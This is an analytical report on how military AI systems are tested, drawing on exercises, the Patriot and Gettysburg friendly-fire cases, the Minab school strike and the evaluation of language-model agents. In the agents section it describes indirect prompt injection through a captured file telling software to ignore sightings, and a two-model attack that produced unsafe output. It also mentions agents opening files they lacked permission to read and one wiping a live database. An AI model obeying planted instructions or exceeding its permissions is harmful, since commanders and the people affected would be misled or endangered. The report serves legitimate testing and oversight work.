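When organisers publish a number, it usually concerns speed. During an Army exercise in Colorado in March 2026, Marines cut the time needed for airspace deconfliction (making sure that a rocket's path is clear of friendly aircraft) by up to 80 per cent, according to DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026). The most important result would be the number of conflicts that the faster process missed, because each of them could kill a friendly crew. Speed is easier to measure, since counting missed conflicts requires an accurate record of every aircraft and rocket path.

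### WarMatrix: used and tested in the same wargame

In a wargame, people make decisions in an imaginary conflict and umpires work out what happens next. In March 2026 the US Air Force held a two-week wargame called GE 26 with more than 150 participants. It was the first operational use of WarMatrix, which combines AI tools with physics-based simulation to help staff plan moves and decide their outcomes. *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) also calls the event an "initial operating concept test" of the tool.

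The Air Force tested WarMatrix while using it to produce advice for the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff on future forces. If the tool overstated a missile's range, the error could have reached the advice before anyone finished evaluating the tool. Human umpires make mistakes too, and WarMatrix's records of decisions and evidence should make errors easier to trace. But the Air Force's account includes no results on the accuracy of WarMatrix's outcomes.

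A later briefing, the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, claims that more than 150 users cut the time for developing wargames and operational plans by 70 to 80 per cent. It puts the traditional time for a wargame at 12 to 18 months, so if that was the baseline, the new time would be about two and a half to five and a half months. The briefing schedules the first software release for winter 2026, well after the wargame that informed the service's leaders.

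*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk and published by the US Naval War College, gives a more useful evaluation of a related tool, the Air Force Wargaming Institute's AI system MAGE. Analysts used MAGE to identify important findings in data from Global 21, a wargame with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. They kept MAGE's findings separate from their own and then compared the two.

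The AI tools in Global 21 described events well but were unreliable at analysing them. They could detect that a ship had sunk without identifying that the loss would matter three turns later. Part of the problem was that umpires used different names for the same ship when reporting the same fight. In an article published by CIMSEC, the researchers propose giving each unit one identifier and keeping a time-stamped record that links each decision to its reasons and outcome. They limit their conclusions to the tools, network and data of that game.

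MAGE also appears in the Air Force briefing as a component of WarMatrix, so the finding gives WarMatrix's users a reason to check its analysis. The finding has little bearing on the physics-based part that decides who hits whom. To check that part, the Air Force could replay the moves from GE 26 with experienced umpires who have not seen WarMatrix's answers.

Wargames still leave out some aspects of war. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the service doesn't really know how to include the fog of war. He suggested that AI could help by imitating commanders and operators (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Someone would then have to check that the simulated commanders get confused in the same ways as real ones.

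### Mindgame: no results until 2027

In Marine Corps University's Mindgame tournament, the opponent is an AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that the company Strategy Robot built the AI, which adjusts its strategy during play. The university announced the tournament in October 2026. Play began on 1 December and continues until 1 April 2027, so there are no final results yet.

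The scoring will limit what those results can show. Players face the AI in a battle between aircraft carrier groups and in a drone-swarm scenario, and must play each at least five times. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) reports that the final score averages each player's five best games in each scenario. This is a fair way to encourage practice, but it rewards people who play more. If each game were scored only as a win or a loss, a player who beats the AI in just three games out of ten would have about a 76 per cent chance of winning at least five of 20 games, and so of getting a perfect score.

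To measure the AI, the university would need to publish every game in the order played, because repeated play could reveal whether people learn to exploit one of the AI's habits. If a player loses six games and then wins the next ten with the same trick, the AI has a weakness that a short evaluation would probably miss.

### What a mission rehearsal adds

CBS described African Lion as a way to rehearse for the future of warfare. In the strict sense, a mission rehearsal prepares for one planned operation. It can show whether the current version of a system will work in the planned place, at the planned time and with the people assigned, which an earlier operational test could not.

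The reconnaissance drone's operating envelope is European farmland in summer, the conditions in which testers showed that its software worked. An army now plans to use it in a dry coastal region where soldiers and traders drive the same kind of white pickup truck. The original test may have been excellent, but it didn't include these trucks.

A rehearsal can use recent video of the ground the drone will search, showing current traffic and camouflage. The crew who will fly the mission take part, including any operator who has just joined, and follow the operation's rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. If those rules require a second source to confirm each target, the rehearsal will show how long confirmation takes and whether the second source is available at night.

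### Five days before the operation

The staff first compare the new region with the operating envelope, noting the pale ground, the pickups and the dust. They decide in advance what result would be bad enough to stop them using the software. Analysts then go through the past week's video and label 50 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones without seeing the software's answers. They should confirm doubtful cases from other intelligence, because otherwise the software's answers will be checked against the analysts' guesses.

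On farmland the software found 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of civilian ones. On the local video it finds 35 of the 50 military vehicles, or 70 per cent, and wrongly flags 30 of the 200 civilian ones, or 15 per cent. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the sightings are independent, software with a true detection rate of 90 per cent would find 35 or fewer of 50 military vehicles in less than one in 10,000 tests.

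The effect on the crew is worse than either percentage suggests. Suppose they expect to pass ten military vehicles and 300 civilian ones.

| | Farmland performance | Local performance |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 9 | 45 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 13% |
| Checking time, at 40 seconds per alert | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |

The crew then fly the mission twice in a simulator that replays the local video, once with the software and once without it. Each run uses a different stretch of road so that the crew can't remember where the trucks were. If the drone will be over the real road for only 20 minutes, the crew will either leave alerts unchecked or start approving them too quickly. The rehearsal may show that they find more trucks without the software.

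### If the software fails

The safest response is usually to switch off the part that failed and keep the rest. The drone's camera still works, and the crew can search by eye if they have practised. The commander could also restrict the software to a stretch of empty road where it did well, or use its alerts only to decide where to look, not as evidence for a strike. If the plan depends on finding vehicles faster than people can, the commander may have to use another sensor, delay the operation or change its aim.

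Developers will probably offer to retrain the software on the local video. This is sometimes the right choice even with five days left, but the retrained model needs the usual checks, using local video that the developers never received, and the crew needs to practise with it. If there isn't time for both, the staff should save the new version for the next operation.

The commander has to decide whether to use the software now, because only the commander can weigh its faults against the danger of waiting. Someone who answers to neither the commander nor the manufacturer should first state what the evidence supports, because a staff that has spent months on a plan will find it easy to call a failure acceptable. The staff should also tell every other unit that uses the same software about any failures.

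A rehearsal is better at revealing a large problem than at ruling out a moderate one. If the software had found 43 of the 50 military vehicles, the staff couldn't have been sure whether it was 90 per cent reliable or only 80 per cent. Software that is 90 per cent reliable would find 43 or fewer about 23 per cent of the time, and software that is 80 per cent reliable would find 43 or more about 19 per cent of the time. The enemy may also repaint its trucks the day after the rehearsal, so the result may not hold for the mission.

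Neither the official accounts of African Lion nor Hürriyet Daily News's report on Project Convergence describes a rehearsal like this one. A force that has held one has good reasons not to publish a full account, which would reveal where it planned to operate and what its software can't detect. Once the operation is over and developers have fixed the fault, the force could publish a short account that leaves out the location but states how many local vehicles the staff used, how far performance fell, and whether the commander switched the software off.

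## What has combat revealed that training and testing missed?

Armed forces seldom publish what a rehearsal found, but they usually investigate when one of their weapons kills their own people. The best-documented case is Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot was highly automated, but it was not AI in the modern sense, because its computer classified aircraft and missiles using criteria that engineers had written and did not learn from data. The case is still relevant because Patriot crews, like many operators of AI-enabled systems today, had to watch a machine's judgments and stop the bad ones.

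### Two shootdowns in Iraq

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The crews had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

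An operator must authorise each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies, where a computer is much more likely to mistake one object for another. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns.

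In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard.

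British investigators thought the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, puts the time at under ten seconds. The public accounts don't resolve the difference, which affects the lesson because a crew with a minute can ask another unit what it sees, while a crew with ten seconds can do little more than decide whether to trust the screen.

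After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready, which gave officers time for a second look. Later in the invasion, radar interference caused the system to show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A battalion-level officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley's reconstruction, the officer only meant for them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

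The precaution commanders adopted after the first accident therefore helped cause the second. If a crew had practised the new procedure in a simulator with a false track, they would probably have discovered that "ready" would cause the system to fire.

### Software, equipment, crews and commanders

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but the design was flawed if it classified a returning aircraft as a missile.

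In a separate failure, the Tornado's identification equipment (IFF) probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

The crew were fully trained by the Army's standards, but that training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track everything else in the air. The result was automation bias, which later experiments studied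 in people identifying aircraft.

Commanders had also left the battery poorly connected. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. Planners had routed returning aircraft without accounting for the Patriot batteries' locations or the range of their missiles.

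American and British officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and said a failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the Tornado's IFF. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, also rejects a single cause and draws lessons for Australia's air-defence missiles. The broader explanation is more useful to testers, because testing only the transponder would have left the software, training and routing unchanged.

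### The warnings before the war

The Defense Science Board wrote that poor performance by the encrypted IFF mode "has been seen in many training exercises". The exercises had therefore already exposed the problem, but it never attracted enough support for a lasting fix, which puzzled the board's task force. The public summary doesn't include the names of the exercises or how often IFF failed in them.

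Hawley found that Patriot had also misclassified what it tracked in a series of earlier operational tests. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operators' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no test checked whether they could.

Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. He writes that a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This is Hawley's account of his own foresight, and a correct warning is easier to recognise after an accident. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system too readily, which supports his main criticisms.

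The inaction was partly due to administrative rules. If an Army test finds a hardware fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan to fix it before the equipment is released, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. Hawley found no equivalent for faults in training. The evaluator judged it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible. Calling an operator's mistake a "training issue" was therefore a convenient way to get equipment through a test, and most problems labelled that way were never solved.

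The same thing nearly happened again with the software meant to correct the faults of 2003. The unit chosen to test it finished its scheduled training without reaching the required performance, and organisers rewrote events to suit what the crews could do. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, yet the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Hawley uses government auditors' term "hollow test" for one that meets the testing requirement but adds no knowledge.

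By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley still saw similar errors in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not practised.

### Aegis and the USS *Gettysburg*

In 2003, two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. As one of its remedies, the Army included a larger command post in the new software test. The post was modelled on the combat information centre of a cruiser equipped with Aegis, the Navy's automated system for tracking threats and controlling a ship's weapons. In that centre, a team of specialists works around the captain.

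A bigger team did not prevent a similar accident in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first hit its target, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the cruiser's team had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, who had attacked the ships earlier that night. The captain decided to shoot based on bad information, whereas the launch at the F/A-18 in Iraq was automatic.

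IFF was again unreliable, and so was Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft. Both had been failing for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected Aegis ships generally, and officials said they had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. More than 30 American surface warships had been through sustained combat in the region, and the fighting exposed software errors that peacetime use had not.

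The cruiser's training record is the most useful comparison with Patriot. The cruiser was supposed to direct air defence for the carrier's strike group, but it operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. In Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a strike-group official said the ships needed more than two days of sailing together, because they had worked through a list of events without time to try again when something failed. Patriot's trainers had also counted completed events instead of checking what crews could do. During the shootdown, the officer supervising the battle gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the missiles were launched.

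U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion in the group, but omits the equipment faults described in the investigation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote more frankly that he had failed to assess the total risk building up from the equipment's condition and the crews' proficiency. An exercise that tests equipment and crews separately could also miss that risk, because a crew that has practised together for months may cope with a failed IFF system, and a new team may cope when everything works.

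### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

In the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, staff at US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude and Maven, the Palantir AI targeting system that also appeared at African Lion. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites press reports that the staff used the two systems to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It also cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

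These figures show that the military used AI on a large scale, but not how many targets the AI proposed. Software can move a target that was already known up a list, and staff may have chosen many of the 13,000 by older methods.

Much less is public about testing and training. The main accounts of the campaign don't give a prewar error rate for Maven and Claude or describe how long the staff had trained with them. Classified tests may exist, although the Pentagon's manual on operational testing does not cover generative models such as Claude. Kane and Chaudhry, who support faster adoption, argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys. In May it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but they say it did not add evaluators to match.

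### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

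By late September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its investigation. Most public information about the cause comes from a Bloomberg report based on anonymous current and former officials. Other outlets have repeated that report, so their accounts do not independently confirm it.

Satellite images support part of the account of the faulty intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial images indicate that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch. Some American analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school.

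Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target preparation that took hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site. These accounts are evidence that AI played a role in the process, but they are second-hand, and outsiders can't yet check them against the investigation.

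Nobody has publicly established that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. The press accounts also do not identify anything that Claude produced about this target. A wrong database entry could have led to the same strike without any AI.

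Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped staff process large amounts of information, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said these functions had already found some anomalies.

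Witnesses told Congress in September, however, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). That month, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

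Cooper and the critics could both be right. An officer can have full authority to reject a target and still approve it if the record is wrong and the officer believes the software has checked the record.

### What a better simulation could have exposed

A good simulator could have revealed some of these failures, but others happened because people did not act on what they knew or took risks that no tester could have prevented.

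| Failure | Could a test have exposed it? | Decision outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot mistakes aircraft for missiles | Yes, and operational tests did | The Army fielded later versions without a full fix |
| "Ready" order fires a missile | Yes, with a false track and the new procedure | Commanders changed the procedure during the war |
| Unreliable IFF before 2003 | Yes, and exercises did | Nobody secured a lasting fix |
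| *Gettysburg* works poorly with its group | Yes, in a longer joint exercise with faulty equipment | The ships trained together briefly and then separated |
| Outdated record of the Minab site | Only with independent information about the site | Analysts' notes stayed outside the main database |
| Staff expect Maven to catch old intelligence | Yes, with outdated records planted in the data | The Pentagon cut civilian-protection staff |

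A simulation of the Iran campaign could easily have missed the error at Minab. If testers had checked each site's identity against the military's own database, they would have scored a strike on the school as a success. To catch the error, they would have needed recent imagery and analysts who had not seen the database. Testers could also have planted 50 outdated records among 1,000 targets, then counted how many Maven flagged and how many the staff caught in the minutes available. If the staff had caught 40 in three hours but only ten in five minutes, commanders would have known how many more errors they were likely to miss on the faster schedule.

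Commanders and politicians might have kept to the schedule anyway, because they decide whether to accept the risks that testers measure. In the Patriot case, the Army had evidence of the danger and went to war without correcting the fault.

### Why these accidents don't give a failure rate

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion hit friendly aircraft, a rate that Hawley calculates as 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board points out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown for every 20,000. Both calculations are correct. Hawley's figure is more useful to an officer deciding how far to trust a launch, and the Board's to a pilot who wants to know the risk on each flight.

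Neither is a reliable forecast. With only 11 engagements, the true share of errors could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, even if every engagement had the same independent chance of error. The chances actually differed, because commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown. A later war would also have different software, crews and numbers of aircraft in the sky.

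Investigators also tend to study accidents that kill people or destroy something expensive. Hawley heard only anecdotes about several near misses involving Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War. In Iran, a missile that hit an empty warehouse because of an equally outdated record might never have prompted an inquiry. Minab therefore shows that at least one of 13,000 strikes went badly wrong, but not how many others did. To estimate that number, Central Command would have to sample the strikes at random, including those nobody complained about, and have independent analysts establish what was at each site. Comparing the results with a similar sample from a campaign without AI would be a first step towards learning whether the software had made such errors more or less common.

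## Do these methods work for language models and AI agents?

In the Iran campaign, Central Command's staff used Claude, a language model, alongside Maven. A language model is harder to test than the drone's truck detector because users can ask it for almost anything, from a summary to a computer program. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often memory. Most current agents run on a language model, so they have its problems and several of their own.

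A brigade headquarters might have an AI agent that can task its reconnaissance drone. An officer asks the agent to find a supply column and estimate when it will reach a bridge. The agent searches old reports, picks an area, sends the drone, compares the truck detector's results with another source and drafts a message. Testers can still use simulators, hidden scenarios and inserted errors, but it is harder to predict from a good score how the agent will perform on next month's missions.

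### Open-ended inputs

Testers of the truck detector can list most of the conditions that matter, such as light, range, weather and cover, but nobody can do the same for every question an officer might ask a language model. A model that scores well on one kind of question may not score well on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions and up to 94 per cent of questions about things that do not exist. Newer models may do much better, but a headquarters would still need scores for the kinds of question its officers ask.

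The enemy can write some of the inputs too. For example, soldiers might copy the files from a captured phone into the report archive, and one file might contain text instructing any software that reads it to ignore sightings near the river. An ordinary input check would pass the file because it has the right format, but the language model may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

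Armed forces have long used red teams, people who play the enemy, to find such weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that AI developers have narrowed the practice to attacks on individual models and neglect the systems and users around them. A red team that only typed trick questions to the headquarters agent would miss the problem with the phone.

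### Different answers to the same question

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even at settings that users expect to remove the variation, so one successful run is weak evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent takes a forbidden action in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a violation. At ten minutes each, these runs take 500 hours, or about a day if 20 copies run at once in a constructive simulation. If an officer has to take part in every run, the test takes 500 hours of officer time. Testers have to repeat the runs for each new version of the model.

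Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the share of runs in which every step succeeds is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 18 runs in 100 contain at least one failure. For 99 per cent of runs to have no failures, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

The steps in a real task are not independent, partly because the same conditions affect all of them. Suppose that on nine days in ten the radio links work and each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, but on the tenth day jamming reduces this to 90.9 per cent. The average is still 99 per cent per step, but the agent completes 98 per cent of its runs on ordinary days and only about 15 per cent under jamming. Its overall rate is 90 per cent, which is better than the simple formula predicts. But the brigade will probably need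 the agent most on days with jamming, when it fails about 85 per cent of the time.

Each step also builds on the last. An agent that picks the wrong road at step three may carry out the remaining 17 steps correctly and still report the wrong column. It may also recover by searching elsewhere when the drone finds the road empty. Testers therefore need to score whole runs and keep a record of the steps, because separate scores for each step don't show whether an early error carried through to the result or was corrected.

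### Memory, new tools and new versions

An agent with memory can make one run depend on another as well. Say testers run 100 missions in ten batches of ten, and the agent keeps its memory within each batch. If the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 missions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones:

100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

A tester who treated them as 100 separate trials would be far too confident in the result. Memory also makes an agent that has served for a month different from the one that passed the test, even if nobody has changed the software.

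People also change the software, often quickly. During the first two weeks of the Iran war, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 apps, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). They had to deliver a first version of each within 24 hours. One app summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours. About half of the tools were still in use months later. The figures come from one official's interview with DefenseScoop, which reported no independent check.

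No test agency could run a normal operational test in 24 hours. That timeline may be acceptable for a tool that summarizes cargo movements, because staff can check the summary against the underlying data and a mistake will usually cause delays rather than deaths. It would be much harder to defend for an agent that recommends targets.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed public analysis of these problems in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and they argue that agents weaken all of them.

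The paper illustrates the argument with five imagined command-and-control systems. One maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of ships, one drafts campaign plans, one coordinates different levels of command, one connects allies' systems, and one reassigns units as a battle develops. The table pairs each assumption with an example based on these scenarios.

| What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
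|---|---|
| They can sort possible actions into groups and sample each group | Two transfers of units look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected an hour before it attacks |
| They know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses which ships' sensors to consult |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | An ally's system joins, with different rules of engagement |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and get different plans |
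| A result stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory passes its guesses to the next watch as if they were observations |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and nobody can tell whether it used new intelligence or misread the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents for supply, strikes and reconnaissance each write a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables |
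| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them, and approval becomes routine |

An assurance case uses an argument to connect test evidence to a claim about the fielded system. Richard and colleagues think this argument is the weak part when the system is an agent. Even if the test is well run and the claim is clear, the fielded agent may have different memory, sources and partners from the one tested.

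Some of the assumptions were already doubtful before language models. The drone's detector also meets conditions its testers did not foresee, and human staff officers remember things, choose their own sources and write different plans from the same briefing. But most of the problems in the table can occur together in one agent, and one software update can cause every copy to start making the same new mistake at once, which would be very unusual among the officers in a headquarters.

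The paper is a review. Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, and they say nobody has tested it empirically. They chose their dozen or so interviewees through personal contacts, and classified programmes may have solutions they could not see. The examples are convincing as ways a test could mislead, but they do not establish how often one would.

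### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. For seven of the eight assumptions, they derive ten narrower claims that testers might support if the necessary methods mature. For example, testers could defend the claim that one version of the headquarters agent, with four named data sources and an empty starting memory, never gave orders without approval in 300 simulated searches over farmland, but not the broader claim that the agent never does so. If the runs were independent, that result would put the failure rate under those conditions below 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

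The first step is to limit the agent's job. Developers of driverless cars specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then draw test scenarios from that specification. An army can similarly specify that the agent may advise on searches in one region, but the enemy's behaviour is harder to specify than the weather.

Testers also have to judge how the agent reached its answer. The agent might locate the column correctly after reading a file it had no permission to open, or by guessing after a sensor failed. A score for the final answer would hide both faults. Records of long runs are tedious to read, so developers increasingly ask a second language model to grade them. Richard and colleagues warn against relying on these grades, and consider model judges better suited to sorting through runs than to certifying a system. In one study they cite, researchers changed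 an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent.

Separate software can enforce some rules without relying on anyone's judgment. A checker could block any route that crosses a border or a no-fly zone before the agent sends the drone along it. The flight limiter on the X-62A worked on the same principle. Testers can attack the checker directly without predicting everything the agent might try. This works well for borders, but "do not leave the main force exposed" is much harder to write as a rule that software can check.

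Variation between runs can be a finding. If the agent recommends the northern route in 70 of 100 identical runs and the southern route in 30, a commander should know that before treating either as the best plan. Testers also need to know how much results vary between runs to tell whether a change has improved anything. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy on ten recent methods for coordinating agents. For seven of the methods, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

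### Groups of agents

When one agent passes its work to another, testers no longer control what the second agent receives. An early mistake can also look more certain as it is passed on. For example, the first agent writes that a column is "possibly" at the crossroads, the second drops "possibly", and the third plans a strike as if the location were confirmed.

Models that are safe on their own can also produce unsafe results when combined. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, described by Richard and colleagues, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two models together. Each model alone complied with less than 3 per cent of the same attacks. The experiment involved deliberate misuse of two civilian models, so the 43 per cent figure does not predict how often attacks would succeed in a military headquarters. But it is a good reason to attack the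 whole group of agents in a test, and to test the group again when someone adds an agent.

Testers can plant faults where one agent passes its work to another. They might change one grid reference in the first agent's report, then trace how far the error spreads and check whether any agent or officer catches it. This resembles inserting false targets into the truck detector's output, except that testers have to follow the error through several agents.

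Using several agents provides less protection than it seems to if they all run on the same model, because three agents that agree on a target may have made the same mistake for the same reason. Buying models from different suppliers reduces that risk but gives testers more combinations to examine.

### The missing test of supervision

Most military promises depend on the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues identify it as a problem but do not assess how to test it because, they explain, the methods come from human-factors research outside the documents they reviewed. Testers also need to know how well an agent performs before they can judge whether an officer relies on it too much.

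The methods for measuring human-AI teams would help, but they are harder to apply to agents. A drone operator can check a box that an AI has drawn around a truck in a few seconds. If an agent takes 20 steps and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing the whole run takes ten minutes, so an officer under pressure will probably read only the conclusion.

Testers could measure this by planting the same kind of error at step three in some runs and step 19 in others. If officers catch most of the late errors and few of the early ones, their approval means only that the conclusion looked reasonable. Testers should also record every rejection and the reason for it, because a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether officers are still reading.

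### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched a system of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology, and three regional commands are partners.

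MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network's first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting. Units are meant to draw agents from this shared network instead of building their own tools. One team could then test an agent thoroughly for many units, but any fault the team missed would reach all of them.

The launch announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the department does not appear to have published any test results since. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest from the Pentagon's operational test office, covers a period that ended nine months before the launch. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had not commented on their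 status. Classified test results may exist.

People outside the programme disagree about what agents can do. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) includes comments from two of them, neither about Agent Network. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or fragment it produces, so it cannot reliably solve problems that need more. The argument is weaker for agents than for models alone, because an agent can hand a hard calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, said he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database.

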